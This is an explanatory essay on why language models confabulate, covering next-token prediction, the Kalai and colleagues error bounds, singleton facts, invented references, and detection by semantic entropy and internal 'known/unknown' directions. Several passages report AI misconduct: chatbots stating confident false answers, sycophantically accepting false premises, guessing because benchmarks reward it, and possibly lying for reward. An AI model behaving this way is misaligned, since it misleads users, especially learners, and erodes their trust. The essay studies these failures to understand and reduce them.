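# Confabulation in Language Models: Why They Answer When Uncertain and What It Does to Learners

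## What does it mean for a language model to confabulate?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek are language models that companies have adapted for conversation. A language model confabulates when it gives a plausible, specific and false answer where a careful person would admit they don't know. This is a characteristic fault of language models, and most people call it "hallucination".

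Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) give a small example in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. On 11 November 2025 they asked three chatbots, running GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a DeepSeek model, "What does PGGB stand for?" ChatGPT said the letters have several meanings and gave "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth" as one of the most common. Claude answered "Privately Held Global Growth and Income Fund", which it described as a fund that trades on the New York Stock Exchange. DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three are wrong. Claude's answer does not fit the letters, and a privately held fund would not normally trade on a stock exchange. The paper's diagram of how models are made includes an expansion that does fit, "Production Guild of Great Britain", and another acceptable reply, "I don't know". None of the chatbots gave either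 reply or asked where the user had come across the letters.

### How a model writes a sentence

A model writes in small steps. It handles text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and at each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next, given everything written so far. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and runs the calculation again on the longer text. The pick need not be the likeliest token. As Pantsar and Fabry (2024), in *How Not to Talk about Chatbot Mistakes*, explain, ChatGPT can choose at random among the most probable ones, to imitate the variety of human writing. This is why the same question can bring different answers on different occasions. In symbols, the probability of a whole text is the product of the steps:

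p(w₁ w₂ … wₙ) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

Here each w is a token and the bar means "given". No term in the formula stands for whether the text is true.

Kalai and colleagues give the example of a sentence that begins "Adam Tauman Kalai was born on…". The patterns of English make it almost certain that a month and a number no higher than 31 will follow, but they don't determine which month or which number. If the training text never mentioned his birthday, the model may spread its probability more or less evenly over the whole year. The software will still pick a date, because it picks something at every step, and the finished sentence will read as smoothly as one with the right date. That fluency is very poor evidence that the date is correct, because it comes from patterns that occur millions of times in the training text, while the birthday is a single fact that may not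 occur there at all.

"I don't know" is also a possible continuation. Whether it comes out depends on how probable training has made it.

### How developers make a chatbot

In *pretraining*, the first stage of training, developers give the model an enormous body of text and adjust its internal numbers until it predicts the next token well. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned from 8 million web pages, and its successors learned from far more. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out that the text has no labels marking statements as true or false, and the model is trained only on examples of fluent language. False statements in the text cause some errors, but Kalai and colleagues show that, for statistical reasons, a model would produce falsehoods even if every training sentence were correct.

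A pretrained model continues text and has no particular tendency to answer questions. *Post-training* turns it into an assistant. Developers show it example answers, ask people which of two replies they prefer, and use programs to reward replies that a machine can check. Each of these methods makes the favoured kind of reply more likely. According to Pantsar and Fabry, developers want the model's language to be coherent, factually accurate, and neither harmful nor offensive. Post-training does reduce the number of false answers. But in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk on the research with Kalai, Vempala argues that when post-training penalises "I don't know" as heavily as an error, the model ends up guessing with confidence.

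*Evaluation* is the testing of models on benchmarks, fixed sets of questions with known answers. One benchmark, SimpleQA, has 4,326 short factual questions. A reply to such a question can be right, wrong or an admission of not knowing. Most benchmarks score the last two the same, so a model can raise its score by guessing. Kalai and colleagues point out that developers choose their data, designs and training methods partly by these scores, so models end up with the habits that the tests reward.

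### Confabulation, abstention and calibration

A *confabulation* is a plausible false statement that a model presents as fact without adequate support. This excludes fiction written on request and guesses that the model marks as guesses. In *Stranger than Fiction*, a philosophical paper on confabulation in people, Bortolotti (2017) prefers definitions based on missing evidence to those based on falsehood, because someone with no evidence can still be right by accident. Similarly, a model that names a stranger's birthday without evidence will be right about once in 365 tries. The correct answer falls outside the definition above because it is true, but the user has no more reason to trust it than the wrong ones. Researchers still mostly count false answers, because a grader can look up whether an answer is false but can't easily see what it was based on.

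An *abstention* is a response that declines to give an answer because the model lacks grounds for one. Saying "I don't know" is an abstention, and so is asking for missing information. Refusing to explain how to make a weapon is not, since the model may well have the answer. Abstaining every time would prevent confabulation. Kalai and colleagues remark that a program that completed everything with "I don't know" would never state a falsehood, but nobody would use such a program. A useful model has to abstain on the right questions, and for that it needs some measure of how likely its answer is to be correct.

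*Calibration* is how well such a measure matches the facts. The usual illustration, which Kalai and colleagues also use, is a weather forecaster. The forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 30% of the days with a 30% forecast, on 70% of the days with a 70% forecast, and so on for every figure. For a model, of the answers given 70% confidence, about 70% should be right:

P(answer is correct | confidence = t) = t, for every t

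Calibration is different from accuracy. A forecaster who has learned only that it rains three days in ten, and so forecasts a 30% chance of rain every morning, is calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella. OpenAI gives a similar example of a small model that has learned no Māori. Asked a question in Māori, it can simply reply that it doesn't know, whereas a model that has learned a little Māori has to judge whether it knows enough to answer.

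Calibration alone does not prevent confabulation. Suppose a model has no information about a person's birthday and gives each date a probability of 1/365. Those probabilities are perfectly calibrated. But if the software then states one of the dates as fact, the reader gets a false answer 364 times out of 365. The output has to show the reader that confidence is low, by abstaining or at least hedging.

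### Errors that look the same on the screen

A reader cannot tell from a false answer alone what caused it. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues think it is unhelpful to group errors with different causes together (*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, 2024). Their research group, OATML, adds in its 2024 summary of the same title that different causes need different solutions.

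Some false answers repeat errors in the training data. If thousands of web pages repeat a popular misconception, a model trained on them is likely to repeat it every time. In *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?*, de Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues (2026) call such a model "misinformed" and do not count the error as a confabulation. Correcting the pages would help with this kind of error, but "Perfect Guard Group Buy" probably did not come from an incorrect page.

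A reasoning error is different again, because the model has the information it needs but mishandles it. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a model claiming that SPELL has three Ls. The word is in the prompt, but models process text as tokens, which hide the individual letters. The distinction is not sharp, though. Kalai and colleagues call miscounted letters a hallucination, and de Boer and colleagues list multi-step reasoning and trick questions among the conditions that bring on confabulation.

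Farquhar and colleagues set aside cases where a model "lies" in pursuit of a reward. A false answer is a lie in any useful sense only if the correct answer is available inside the model and the model gives a different one because doing so earns a reward. When a model confabulates, there is no such hidden answer. Lies and confabulations can be impossible to tell apart from the outside, so accusing a model of deception requires evidence beyond the wrong answer.

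Models also sometimes agree with a user's mistake, which researchers call *sycophancy*. De Boer and colleagues give the example "Explain why vaccines cause autism", a prompt that treats a false claim as settled, and class false replies to it as confabulation. It seems better to separate sycophancy from confabulation where possible, because a model that answers a neutral version of the question correctly but goes along with the loaded one does not lack the information. But the two often occur together. A reply that accepts the premise may also cite a study that does not exist, and that invented study is a confabulation in the full sense.

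### The dispute over the word

Everyone recognises the term "hallucination". In machine learning it first meant filling in details that the input did not support, sometimes on purpose. OATML complains that it has since spread to "almost every kind of being wrong". Psychiatrists object more fundamentally that a hallucination is a sensory experience with no external cause, and a language model has no senses. Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023) therefore recommend "confabulation" in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, though they admit it is less familiar and less vivid.

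In neurology, confabulation means filling gaps in memory with invented material and believing it. Bortolotti describes Henry, a man with frontal brain damage who had been married for 30 years but said it was four months. When asked how he came to have four children in that time, he said they were adopted, though they were his natural children. Henry had filled a gap with something that fitted his other beliefs and then defended it with another invention, but he was not lying. Bortolotti also quotes a definition by the psychologists Max Coltheart and Martha Turner that fits chatbots well: a person who lacks the answer offers one anyway "rather than saying 'I don't know'", with no intention to deceive. *Confabulations in Cases of Dementia* explains that clinicians call confabulation *provoked* when it comes in response to direct questions, and this kind is the closer parallel to what chatbots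 do.

Confabulation in people and in language models is similar only in behaviour. De Boer and colleagues stress that language models have no memory of a personal past and no conscious self that could be mistaken about it, so the mechanisms by which people and models fill gaps are fundamentally different.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has made "confabulation" its official term. Its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024) defines confabulation as the production of "confidently stated but erroneous or false content" that may mislead users. This broad definition also includes replies that stray from the prompt or contradict what the model wrote earlier, and it would cover both a copied misconception and an invented fund.

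Farquhar and colleagues use the word much more narrowly, for answers that are wrong and *arbitrary*, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random numbers used to pick tokens. When asked which protein the drug sotorasib targets, for example, a model given identical instructions sometimes answered KRAS G12C, which is right, and sometimes KRAS G12D, which is wrong. OpenAI describes a similar case in which a widely used chatbot gave three different wrong dates for Kalai's birthday. This narrow definition is practical because anyone can test for it by asking again, and a method of detecting errors called semantic entropy is based on it. But it excludes invented answers that stay the same every time, which mislead readers just as much.

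A third candidate is "bullshit", which the philosopher Harry Frankfurt defined as speech produced without concern for whether it is true. Scientific American's *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes*, written by philosophers who proposed the term in 2024, argues that a chatbot is bullshitting "even when it says true things". This is partly right, since the same token-by-token process produces both true and false sentences, and their style does not differ. But for the same reason, the word does not distinguish the errors from the rest of the output. "Indifferent to truth" is also a poor description of post-training, where developers do reward correct answers. Routledge (2025), in *Has the world gone botshit crazy?*, argues that the label has implausible implications even on Frankfurt's own terms, and that in education it hinders efforts to reduce harm.

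Pantsar and Fabry would drop all three words. They argue that none of these metaphors from the human mind improves anyone's understanding of chatbots' factual mistakes, and they ask what would be lost without them. One loss would be the distinction between an answer with bad support and an answer with none, which the word "mistake" does not convey. We therefore use "confabulation" in the broad sense defined above, and "hallucination" as a synonym because most researchers use it. Neither word, as used here, implies that a model has experiences or beliefs. We note where a finding depends on the narrow sense, which refers to answers that change between attempts.

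### Why learners are a special case

Many people who receive a false answer can catch it. A member of the Production Guild would see at once that "Perfect Guard Group Buy" is nonsense, and a programmer finds out the answer is wrong when the code fails to run. But a student who asks what a term means usually doesn't know, and so lacks the knowledge needed to judge the reply.

The student can judge only how the reply sounds, which is misleading. NIST warns that users often believe false content because of its confident tone, and that models may also invent reasoning or citations to support a wrong answer. A beginner may take an unfamiliar citation as proof that somebody has already checked the answer, whereas an expert would look it up.

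Kalai and colleagues consider small mistakes in helping students study less serious than a sign that overstates an elevator's capacity. That is surely right for any single mistake, but a beginner cannot tell a small mistake from a large one, and later lessons may build on the error.

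## Why does a model trained on true text still state falsehoods?

A pretrained model would still state falsehoods even if its training text contained no errors, because it has to give some probability to sentences it has never seen and often cannot tell which of them are true. Kalai and colleagues formalize this by proving that writing a true statement is at least as hard as judging whether a given statement is true, so whatever causes errors in judging also causes false text.

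### Using a model as a judge

A language model gives every text a probability, so we can use it to classify texts by accepting those above a chosen threshold as valid and rejecting the rest. Kalai and colleagues call this yes-or-no task *is-it-valid*, or IIV.

To score the judge, imagine a large pile of plausible statements. Half of them come from the same source as the training text and are all true. The other half are falsehoods, picked evenly from all the plausible falsehoods there are. The judge's misclassification rate is the share of the pile that it gets wrong, and a judge that tossed a coin would get half wrong. Theorem 1 then reads:

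err ≥ 2 × errᵢᵢᵥ − |V|/|E| − δ

- err is the probability that the model produces an error when it writes.
- errᵢᵢᵥ is the misclassification rate of the judge, with the threshold set at 1/|E|.
- V is the set of valid texts and E the set of plausible errors. The bars count the members, so |V|/|E| is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right.
- δ is the gap |p̂(T) − p(T)|. T is the set of texts above the threshold, p̂(T) is the probability that the model gives to that set, and p(T) is the set's share of the source of the training text.

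The theorem assumes that the source contains no errors at all.

The proof treats the judge's two kinds of mistake separately. The first is accepting a falsehood, which happens when the model gives that falsehood a probability above 1/|E|. The falsehoods share half the pile equally, so each makes up 1/(2|E|) of it. If the judge accepts a falsehood, the model therefore writes it more than twice as often as it appears in the pile.

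Now suppose the judge rejects some true texts. These all fall below the threshold, and they make up some share of the source. The share of the model's output that falls below the threshold must be within δ of that share. Very little of this output can be true, because there are only |V| true texts and each one below the threshold has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest of the output below the threshold must be errors.

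Birthdays show how tight the bound can be. Ignoring leap years and abstentions, suppose a model has seen none of the birthdays people ask it about and gives each date a probability of 1/365. The threshold is 1/364, since each person has 364 wrong dates. Every date falls just below it, so the judge rejects them all. It is wrong only about the true dates, which gives a misclassification rate of one half. No date is above the threshold, so δ is zero, and the theorem puts the error rate at no less than 1 − 1/364. The true rate is 364/365, and both figures round to 99.7%.

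### Why pretraining keeps δ small

The program that answers everything with "I don't know" never states a falsehood, and neither does a model that recites training documents at random. They do not contradict the theorem, because both have a large δ. The reciting model, for example, gives all its probability to texts it has seen. Much of any fresh text from the same source would be new, and the model's δ is exactly that new share.

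Pretraining does not produce models like these. Its objective, *cross-entropy*, is the average of −log p̂(x) over the training texts, so it penalises a model for giving low probability to text that people wrote. If a model gives the set T a probability of 60% when T makes up 70% of real text, slightly raising every probability in T and scaling down the others to keep the total at one would reduce the penalty. Kalai and colleagues show that the slope of the penalty under this adjustment has size δ. If training has reached a point where such a simple adjustment no longer helps, δ must be close to zero.

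This makes δ a weak measure of miscalibration, because it compares the model with reality at only one threshold. A model that gave every text the same probability would also have a δ of zero, despite having learned nothing about the language.

Measurements of real models support the assumption. OpenAI's 2025 preprint of the theorem reprints a chart showing that GPT-4's confidence on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy after pretraining, but much less closely after reinforcement learning. For *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025), Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues sampled many answers to each of a set of open-ended questions, grouped the answers by meaning, and took the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. Pretrained models of many sizes were reliably calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. Instruction-trained models were not,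 and neither were pretrained models that reasoned step by step before answering. This measure of calibration differs from δ, but Nakkiran and colleagues explain the result in the same way, arguing that pretraining makes the improvements that are easy to make.

### Facts that appear only once

The judge does well on text with a pattern, such as spelling, and badly on birthdays, which can't be inferred from anything else about a person. Kalai and colleagues define *arbitrary facts* as questions whose correct answers might as well have been drawn at random, independently for each question. They can estimate the error rate on these facts by counting.

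The method of counting comes from Alan Turing, and I. J. Good published it in 1953. If a naturalist catches 100 butterflies, and 20 of them are each the only one of their species in the net, the *Good–Turing estimate* is that the next butterfly has about a 20% chance of belonging to a species not yet caught. To see why, imagine each butterfly in turn as the last one caught. It would have been a new species exactly when no other butterfly of its species was in the net, which is true of 20 of the 100. On average, the estimate is too high by at most 1/N, where N is the number of butterflies caught.

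Singleton facts in a training text correspond to the lone specimens. The *singleton rate*, sr, is the number of questions that the text answers exactly once, divided by the number of training examples, N. By Turing's argument, this rate is roughly the chance that the next question is one the text never answered.

The last step of the proof uses a neat trick. A model cannot depend on answers it never saw, so one may imagine drawing the correct answers to the unseen questions at random *after* training has finished. On those questions the judge can do no better on average than a coin. Half of its verdicts are wrong, Theorem 1 doubles the half, and the result is an error rate about as large as the share of unseen questions. With the corrections, Theorem 3 holds with at least 99% probability:

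err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here min|E_c| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. The 2 is the number of valid replies to each question, the right answer and "I don't know".

Suppose the training text states birthdays 100 million times, and 20 million of those statements are the only mention of a particular person's birthday. Then sr is 20%. The first correction is 2/364, or about half a percentage point, and the second is about one and a half points. If δ is zero, the pretrained model gives a false date at least about 18% of the time. Kalai and colleagues drop the corrections and say 20%, which is a reasonable approximation for a text this large but not for a small one. If sr stays at 20%, the lower bound falls below 8% with a million mentions. With 10,000, the second correction is 90 points, so the bound is negative and doesn't guarantee any errors.

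Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated model that memorises every birthday it has seen. For birthdays it hasn't seen, it abstains as often as the training text does and otherwise picks a date at random. In the example above, this model would be wrong at most 20.1% of the time. Together with the lower bound, this shows that the singleton rate is close to the lowest error rate that calibration allows.

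The same model shows why adding "I don't know" to the training text doesn't solve the problem. It learns how *often* people say they don't know a birthday, but those people were describing gaps in their own knowledge, which differ from the gaps in the model's.

Country capitals are at the opposite extreme. Nearly all of them appear many times in the training data, so sr is about zero and the bound gives no reason to expect errors. Models rarely get them wrong. But models can still make errors when the bound is zero, as invented references will show.

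*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) gave an earlier and simpler version of the result. It considered a model that writes without a prompt and cannot abstain, and it assumed that every statement missing from the training text is on average equally likely to be true. For example, if half of the posts about who ate what for lunch, where and why appear only once in the training text, a calibrated model should invent about half of the lunches it describes.

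### An experimental test

Nobody outside the companies can count the singletons in a commercial model's training text. Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, therefore built small training sets in which they controlled how often each fact appeared. ("Monofact" is Kalai and Vempala's word for a singleton.)

The first experiments used *bigram* models, which choose each item based only on the one before it. Each model learned from 10,000 rows of film data that listed an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. It then generated 10,000 new rows, and a row counted as a hallucination if it was not in the full list of true ones. As the share of singletons rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false rows rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%.

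The bound subtracts miscalibration, which rose with the singleton share in these models. This is why the result at the top end was below the 100% that a simplified version of the theorem, without the calibration term, would predict. Miao and Kearns used the inequality to predict what should rise and fall together, and the direction came out as predicted. They did not try to check the inequality term by term.

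Next they fine-tuned four language models, two sizes each of T5 and GPT-2, on invented biographies with seven details apiece. The singleton rate ranged from 15.5% to 99.8%, and the models again stated fewer false details when it was lower. To test the calibration term, they deliberately made T5-Small less calibrated. At a singleton rate of about 28%, they repeated 5% of the training examples ten times towards the end of training. The model became overconfident about those examples, and its hallucination rate fell by roughly 40% while its accuracy on direct questions stayed about the same.

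The 40% figure is not a reliable estimate for chatbots, because the same late repetition made hallucination worse in GPT-2, which is closer to them in design. Repetition at the start of GPT-2's training reduced hallucination, but only by 8–10%. The models are also small and old, and the facts were artificial. The published paper lists its reviewers as A.K. of OpenAI and S.S.V. of Georgia Tech, which are the initials and employers of Kalai and Vempala. The experiment is good evidence that the mechanism exists and can have a large effect, but it does not show how much of a current assistant's error rate comes from singletons.

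### Errors from a model that suits the task badly

Theorem 1 applies to any cause of misclassification, not only missing information. A judge also fails if the model behind it cannot represent the distinction the judge has to make.

Kalai and colleagues illustrate this with the *trigram* models of the 1980s and 1990s, which predicted each word from the two words before it. The sentences "She lost it and was completely out of…" and "He lost it and was completely out of…" should end in "her mind" and "his mind" respectively. A trigram model uses only the words "out of" in both cases, so it must give both sentences the same distribution of endings. If the two sentences are equally common, it will choose the wrong ending at least half the time, however much text it is trained on. A model that uses more of the preceding words can avoid this error.

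Language models can miscount the letters in a word. In May 2025, OpenAI researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, and it answered 2 or 3 in all ten trials. The model processes the word as tokens, such as D, EEP, SEE and K, rather than as individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before answering, spelled the word out letter by letter and correctly answered 1. Assuming the two models had similar training data, V3 lacked a suitable method rather than a fact.

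#### Why references go wrong

The singleton argument does not seem to explain invented references, which are among the best-known hallucinations. Scholars publicise their work, so a paper's title appears on personal pages and in CVs, indexes and other papers' reference lists. Kalai and Vempala therefore concluded that references should rarely be singletons, and that there was no statistical necessity for models to invent them.

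Kalai and Vempala suggested that this happens because a neural network is a poor substitute for a database, and the later paper repeats their explanation. A database built from the same training text would store each reference as a separate record and return it whole. A network has to compress millions of references, along with everything else it learns, into one shared set of numbers.

In *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, Niimi (2025) asked GPT-4.1, without web access, for five recent papers on each of 20 topics in computer science and checked all 100 references by hand. Only 15 were entirely correct, while 68 pointed to a real paper but had some details wrong, and 17 matched no known paper.

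Accuracy rose steadily with the number of times other papers had cited the work. The model began to shift from making up details to recalling them at around 90 citations, and reached near-perfect recall at about 1,250. A paper with 90 citations is far from a singleton, so appearing more than once is not nearly enough for the model to recall a reference reliably, and the singleton rate greatly understates the problem.

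Models get references wrong partly because each reference contains several facts. Titles and first authors appear wherever people discuss a paper, and GPT-4.1 learned these first. It began to get co-authors and journals right only for papers with roughly a thousand citations, and volume and page numbers remained unreliable even beyond that. These details seldom appear outside reference lists. The chance of an error also grows with each detail. If a model had an independent 90% chance of getting each of seven details right, it would get the whole reference right less than half the time.

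A model can also blend similar papers together, which a database would not do. GPT-4.1 produced the title "Generative Adversarial Nets: A Review and New Perspectives", with a nearly correct author list. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues wrote one famous paper called "Generative adversarial nets" and another called "Generative adversarial networks", and others have reviewed the subject. The model's title combines them. This error was more likely because each part of the title was very common in the training text.

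Niimi's finding about dates is less convincing. The year was no more accurate for famous papers than for obscure ones, and Niimi infers that the model guesses a year from when the field was active. But Niimi asked for "recent" papers and included a sample record dated 2023 in the prompt, and the four faulty references that Niimi prints in the error analysis are all dated 2023. The model may have followed the sample. Niimi also required five papers and no explanation, so although the model could leave a field blank, it had little room to indicate that it couldn't name five real papers.

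### From pretrained models to assistants

The discussion so far concerns pretrained models, but people mostly use assistants that have been through post-training. Theorem 1 still holds for an assistant, but it no longer implies that the assistant must make errors, because δ may be large. Kalai and colleagues even write that a well-behaved assistant should be poorly calibrated.

In the theorem, calibration means that the model's output resembles its training text in how often it makes confident statements of fact. An assistant that says "I don't know" when asked for any birthday it hasn't seen departs from that text, so it is poorly calibrated in this sense and has a large δ. It can still be calibrated in the everyday sense, which is that its stated confidence matches its accuracy.

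Post-training does disrupt calibration, but not necessarily in this useful way. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compared six models before and after instruction training. Accuracy rose by 3.7% on average, while a standard measure of calibration error rose by 13.1%. Formatting the question as a chat made calibration slightly worse still. A model can lose its calibration by becoming surer of its guesses, in which case it still makes errors even though the theorem's guarantee no longer applies.

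Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, prove a similar result within Kalai and Vempala's original framework. They show that a model cannot avoid hallucination just by giving up calibration. If it assigns probability to statements that were not in its training text, then with high probability some of them are false, and a larger training text does not by itself remove the problem. In this framework, a model avoids hallucination only if it keeps to statements it has seen, which can include "I don't know."

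However, a model that kept to statements it had seen in training would be much less useful. The framework treats all unseen statements as equally likely to be true, which is roughly right for birthdays but wrong for most of science. In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) instead assume that the training data make some unseen statements more plausible than others. They trained models to propose chemical formulas and changes to DNA sequences, then checked the proposals against results from after the models' knowledge cutoffs. Training sets with more singletons led to more correct proposals. If each plausible candidate has an even chance of being true, their formula gives one discovery for every hallucination. Models produce both false birthdays and correct new ideas by going beyond their training text, so a blanket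 ban on doing so would remove both.

### Is hallucination inevitable?

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) argues that no language model, whatever its design or training, can be free of hallucination. This is a much stronger claim than Kalai and colleagues make.

Their proof uses *diagonalization*, a method Georg Cantor invented to compare infinite sets. The proof lists all the models in some broad class, such as those that run in a reasonable time, and all possible questions. It then defines the "correct" answer to the first question as something other than the first model's answer, the correct answer to the second question as something other than the second model's answer, and so on down the list. Every model is then wrong about at least one question. A small change to the construction makes every model wrong about infinitely many. *On the Fundamental Limits of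 LLMs at Scale* (2025) repeats the argument and concludes that hallucination is "pervasive rather than exceptional".

The mathematics is sound, but that conclusion doesn't follow from it. The proof shows that for any class of models, there is some set of correct answers that every model in the class gets at least partly wrong. It constructs this set by choosing answers that differ from the models' outputs. Nothing in the proof connects the set to birthdays, history or anything else people ask about.

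Xu and colleagues' proof that models hallucinate on infinitely many questions also doesn't show how often they do so. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, point out that an infinite set of questions can have a probability as close to zero as one likes. They prove that with enough good training data and a suitable algorithm, the chance of a hallucination can become arbitrarily small, even where the diagonal argument applies. This greatly weakens the significance of Xu and colleagues' result, but the data requirement is hard to meet. For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, most of which nobody will ever publish, the training data would have to cover nearly every question that anyone is likely to ask.

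The more important objection is that Xu and colleagues count "I don't know" as a hallucination whenever an answer exists, because they allow exactly one correct output for each question and call any other output a hallucination. They therefore prove that no model will answer everything correctly, which few people would dispute. If "I don't know" were always acceptable, a program that always outputs it would never hallucinate, and the theorem would not hold.

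OpenAI's preprint offers a slightly more useful program as a counterexample, made up of a calculator and a database of questions and answers. It can give the chemical symbol for gold and add 3 and 8, and it replies "I don't know" to everything else. Because models can abstain when uncertain, OpenAI rejects the claim that falsehoods are inevitable. Vempala sees no reason in principle why post-training could not bring the error rate to zero.

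OpenAI has the stronger argument on the question as Xu and colleagues pose it, but its counterexample, a database program, is an easier case than a neural network. The program can abstain when it searches for a record and finds none. A neural network has no records to search, so it needs some other sign that an answer is missing.

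## Does a model register that it lacks an answer, and why does it answer anyway?

Language models often have an internal signal that they lack an answer. It can be detected in how much their answers vary between attempts, and in their internal activations before they write the first word. But the signal is often too weak to stop them from answering. The best-studied signal also reflects only whether a name is familiar, and a name can be familiar to a model that lacks the fact the user asked for.

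### Asking the model how sure it is

The simplest test is to ask the model. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) had Anthropic's models answer questions, then showed each model its own answers and asked whether they were true or false. They measured a model's confidence by the probability it assigned to "True", which they called *P(True)*. The largest model had 52 billion *parameters*, the internal numbers that training adjusts, and bigger models generally judged their answers better. P(True) was well calibrated when the prompt included worked examples, but less so without them. It also became more accurate when the prompt listed other answers the model had given to the same question.

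Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to estimate, from the question alone, the probability that they would answer correctly. They call this *P(IK)*, for "I know". If a model answers a question correctly in three of ten attempts, its P(IK) should be 0.3. Models learned to do this well for trivia, and the ability partly carried over to arithmetic, coding and story completion. On those tasks, the estimates helped identify which questions a model could answer, but they were poorly calibrated.

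Such an estimate might only measure how hard a question is for any model. To check, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of similar ability that had been trained on different text. Each was somewhat better at predicting its own successes than the other's. This suggests that the estimate is partly specific to the model, but the difference was small, so general difficulty may account for much of it.

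Most of these were pretrained models, and instruction training tends to damage calibration, so the results don't carry over directly to a chatbot. Even on multiple-choice tests, which are a favourable setting, replacing one option with "none of the above" made the models less accurate and less well calibrated. Choosing that option correctly means judging that every other answer is wrong, which is close to what abstention requires.

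### Asking the same question again

Semantic entropy, the method that OATML developed at Oxford, doesn't depend on the model's opinion of its own answer. The software asks the same question about ten times and measures how far the answers disagree in meaning. Comparing the wording alone would not work, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" are different strings of tokens but the same answer. A second language model therefore sorts the answers into groups. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, given the question. The score is the entropy of the groups:

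SE = −Σ P(c) ln P(c)

Here c is a group of answers that share a meaning, P(c) is its probability, and the sum runs over all groups. In the simplest version, P(c) is the fraction of the answers that fall into the group.

If six out of ten answers to the question about sotorasib name KRAS G12C and four name KRAS G12D, the semantic entropy is −(0.6 × ln 0.6 + 0.4 × ln 0.4), or about 0.67. It would be 0 if all ten answers agreed, and ln 10, or about 2.30, if a model gave ten different dates for somebody's birthday. A developer can set a threshold above which the chatbot abstains or looks the answer up.

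When OATML asked LLaMA 2 Chat 70B what the protein STARD10 does, one answer described it as a regulator of the cell's skeleton and another as a regulator of genetic recombination. The protein actually transports lipids. The software that groups answers by meaning can make mistakes. Asked when BSkyB launched its digital service, the same model sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The software treated these as different meanings, so it flagged a correct answer.

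Researchers usually score a detector of this kind by its *AUROC*, the chance that it rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more doubtful than a randomly chosen right one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. Over 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy averaged 0.790, compared with 0.698 for P(True) and 0.691 for an entropy based on exact wording.

OATML takes this as evidence that models are better at "knowing what they don't know" than Kadavath and colleagues had argued. That goes a little too far. A die also gives varied results, but nothing inside it represents uncertainty. Varied answers show that the model isn't much more likely to give one answer than another, but repeated sampling can't show whether anything inside the model marks the answer as missing.

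#### Errors that never vary

If all ten answers had wrongly named KRAS G12D, the semantic entropy would have been 0, the same as if all ten had been right. Sebastian Farquhar, who led the work, acknowledged this in the University of Oxford's announcement (2024): "If an LLM makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that."

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how much this matters. They took a model's preferred answer to each question and sampled 15 more. If all 16 meant the same thing and were wrong, they called the error *self-consistent*. Across four models and two sets of questions, semantic entropy had an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.92 on errors that varied, but only 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent errors. Scores can fall below 0.5 because right answers vary a little and these wrong ones don't, so the method tends to rate the wrong answers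 as safer. P(True) did somewhat better on self-consistent errors, at 0.53 to 0.75.

This weakness matters more in larger models. Across nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, varying errors became much rarer as size increased, while self-consistent errors stayed about as common or became slightly more common.

Some of these errors are probably popular misconceptions, but most probably aren't. Llama 3.1 70B, a much larger model, consistently gave the same wrong answer for only 9.6% of Qwen2.5-14B's self-consistent errors. Llama's size explains part of the difference, but a misconception widespread in the training text would probably have affected both models more often.

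Tan and colleagues also trained a classifier on the model's *hidden state*, the list of numbers that represents each token at each stage of the model's computation. When tested on the kind of questions it was trained on, the classifier scored 0.75 to 0.86 on self-consistent errors. The hidden state evidently contains information about errors that ten identical answers don't reveal.

### Familiar and unfamiliar names

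The hidden state records whether the model recognises a name. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, asked Google's Gemma 2 models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. Then they used a *sparse autoencoder*, a separate network that breaks a hidden state into a few patterns, called *directions*, from a large dictionary.

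One direction was active almost only on known names, such as the film *12 Angry Men* and the song "Yellow Submarine", and another almost only on unknown ones, such as "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine". The same two directions worked for all four kinds of name. The clearest directions were in the model's middle layers, well before it produces a word.

The "unknown" direction could accompany unfamiliar names without affecting the reply, so Ferrando and colleagues added it to the hidden states of the chat version of Gemma 2 2B while the model responded to 100 questions about unknown names. The model declined nearly all of them. Adding the direction also made it decline a question about a famous basketball player. Removing the direction from the model's weights made refusals much rarer.

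The reverse change, adding the "known" direction, was less effective. It led the model to invent facts about Wilson Brown, a nonexistent player it had previously declined to describe, but it reduced refusals only slightly over the whole set of questions. All these effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. The added directions were about twice as large as the hidden state, so the experiment shows that recognition *can* control refusal, but not how strongly it does so in normal use.

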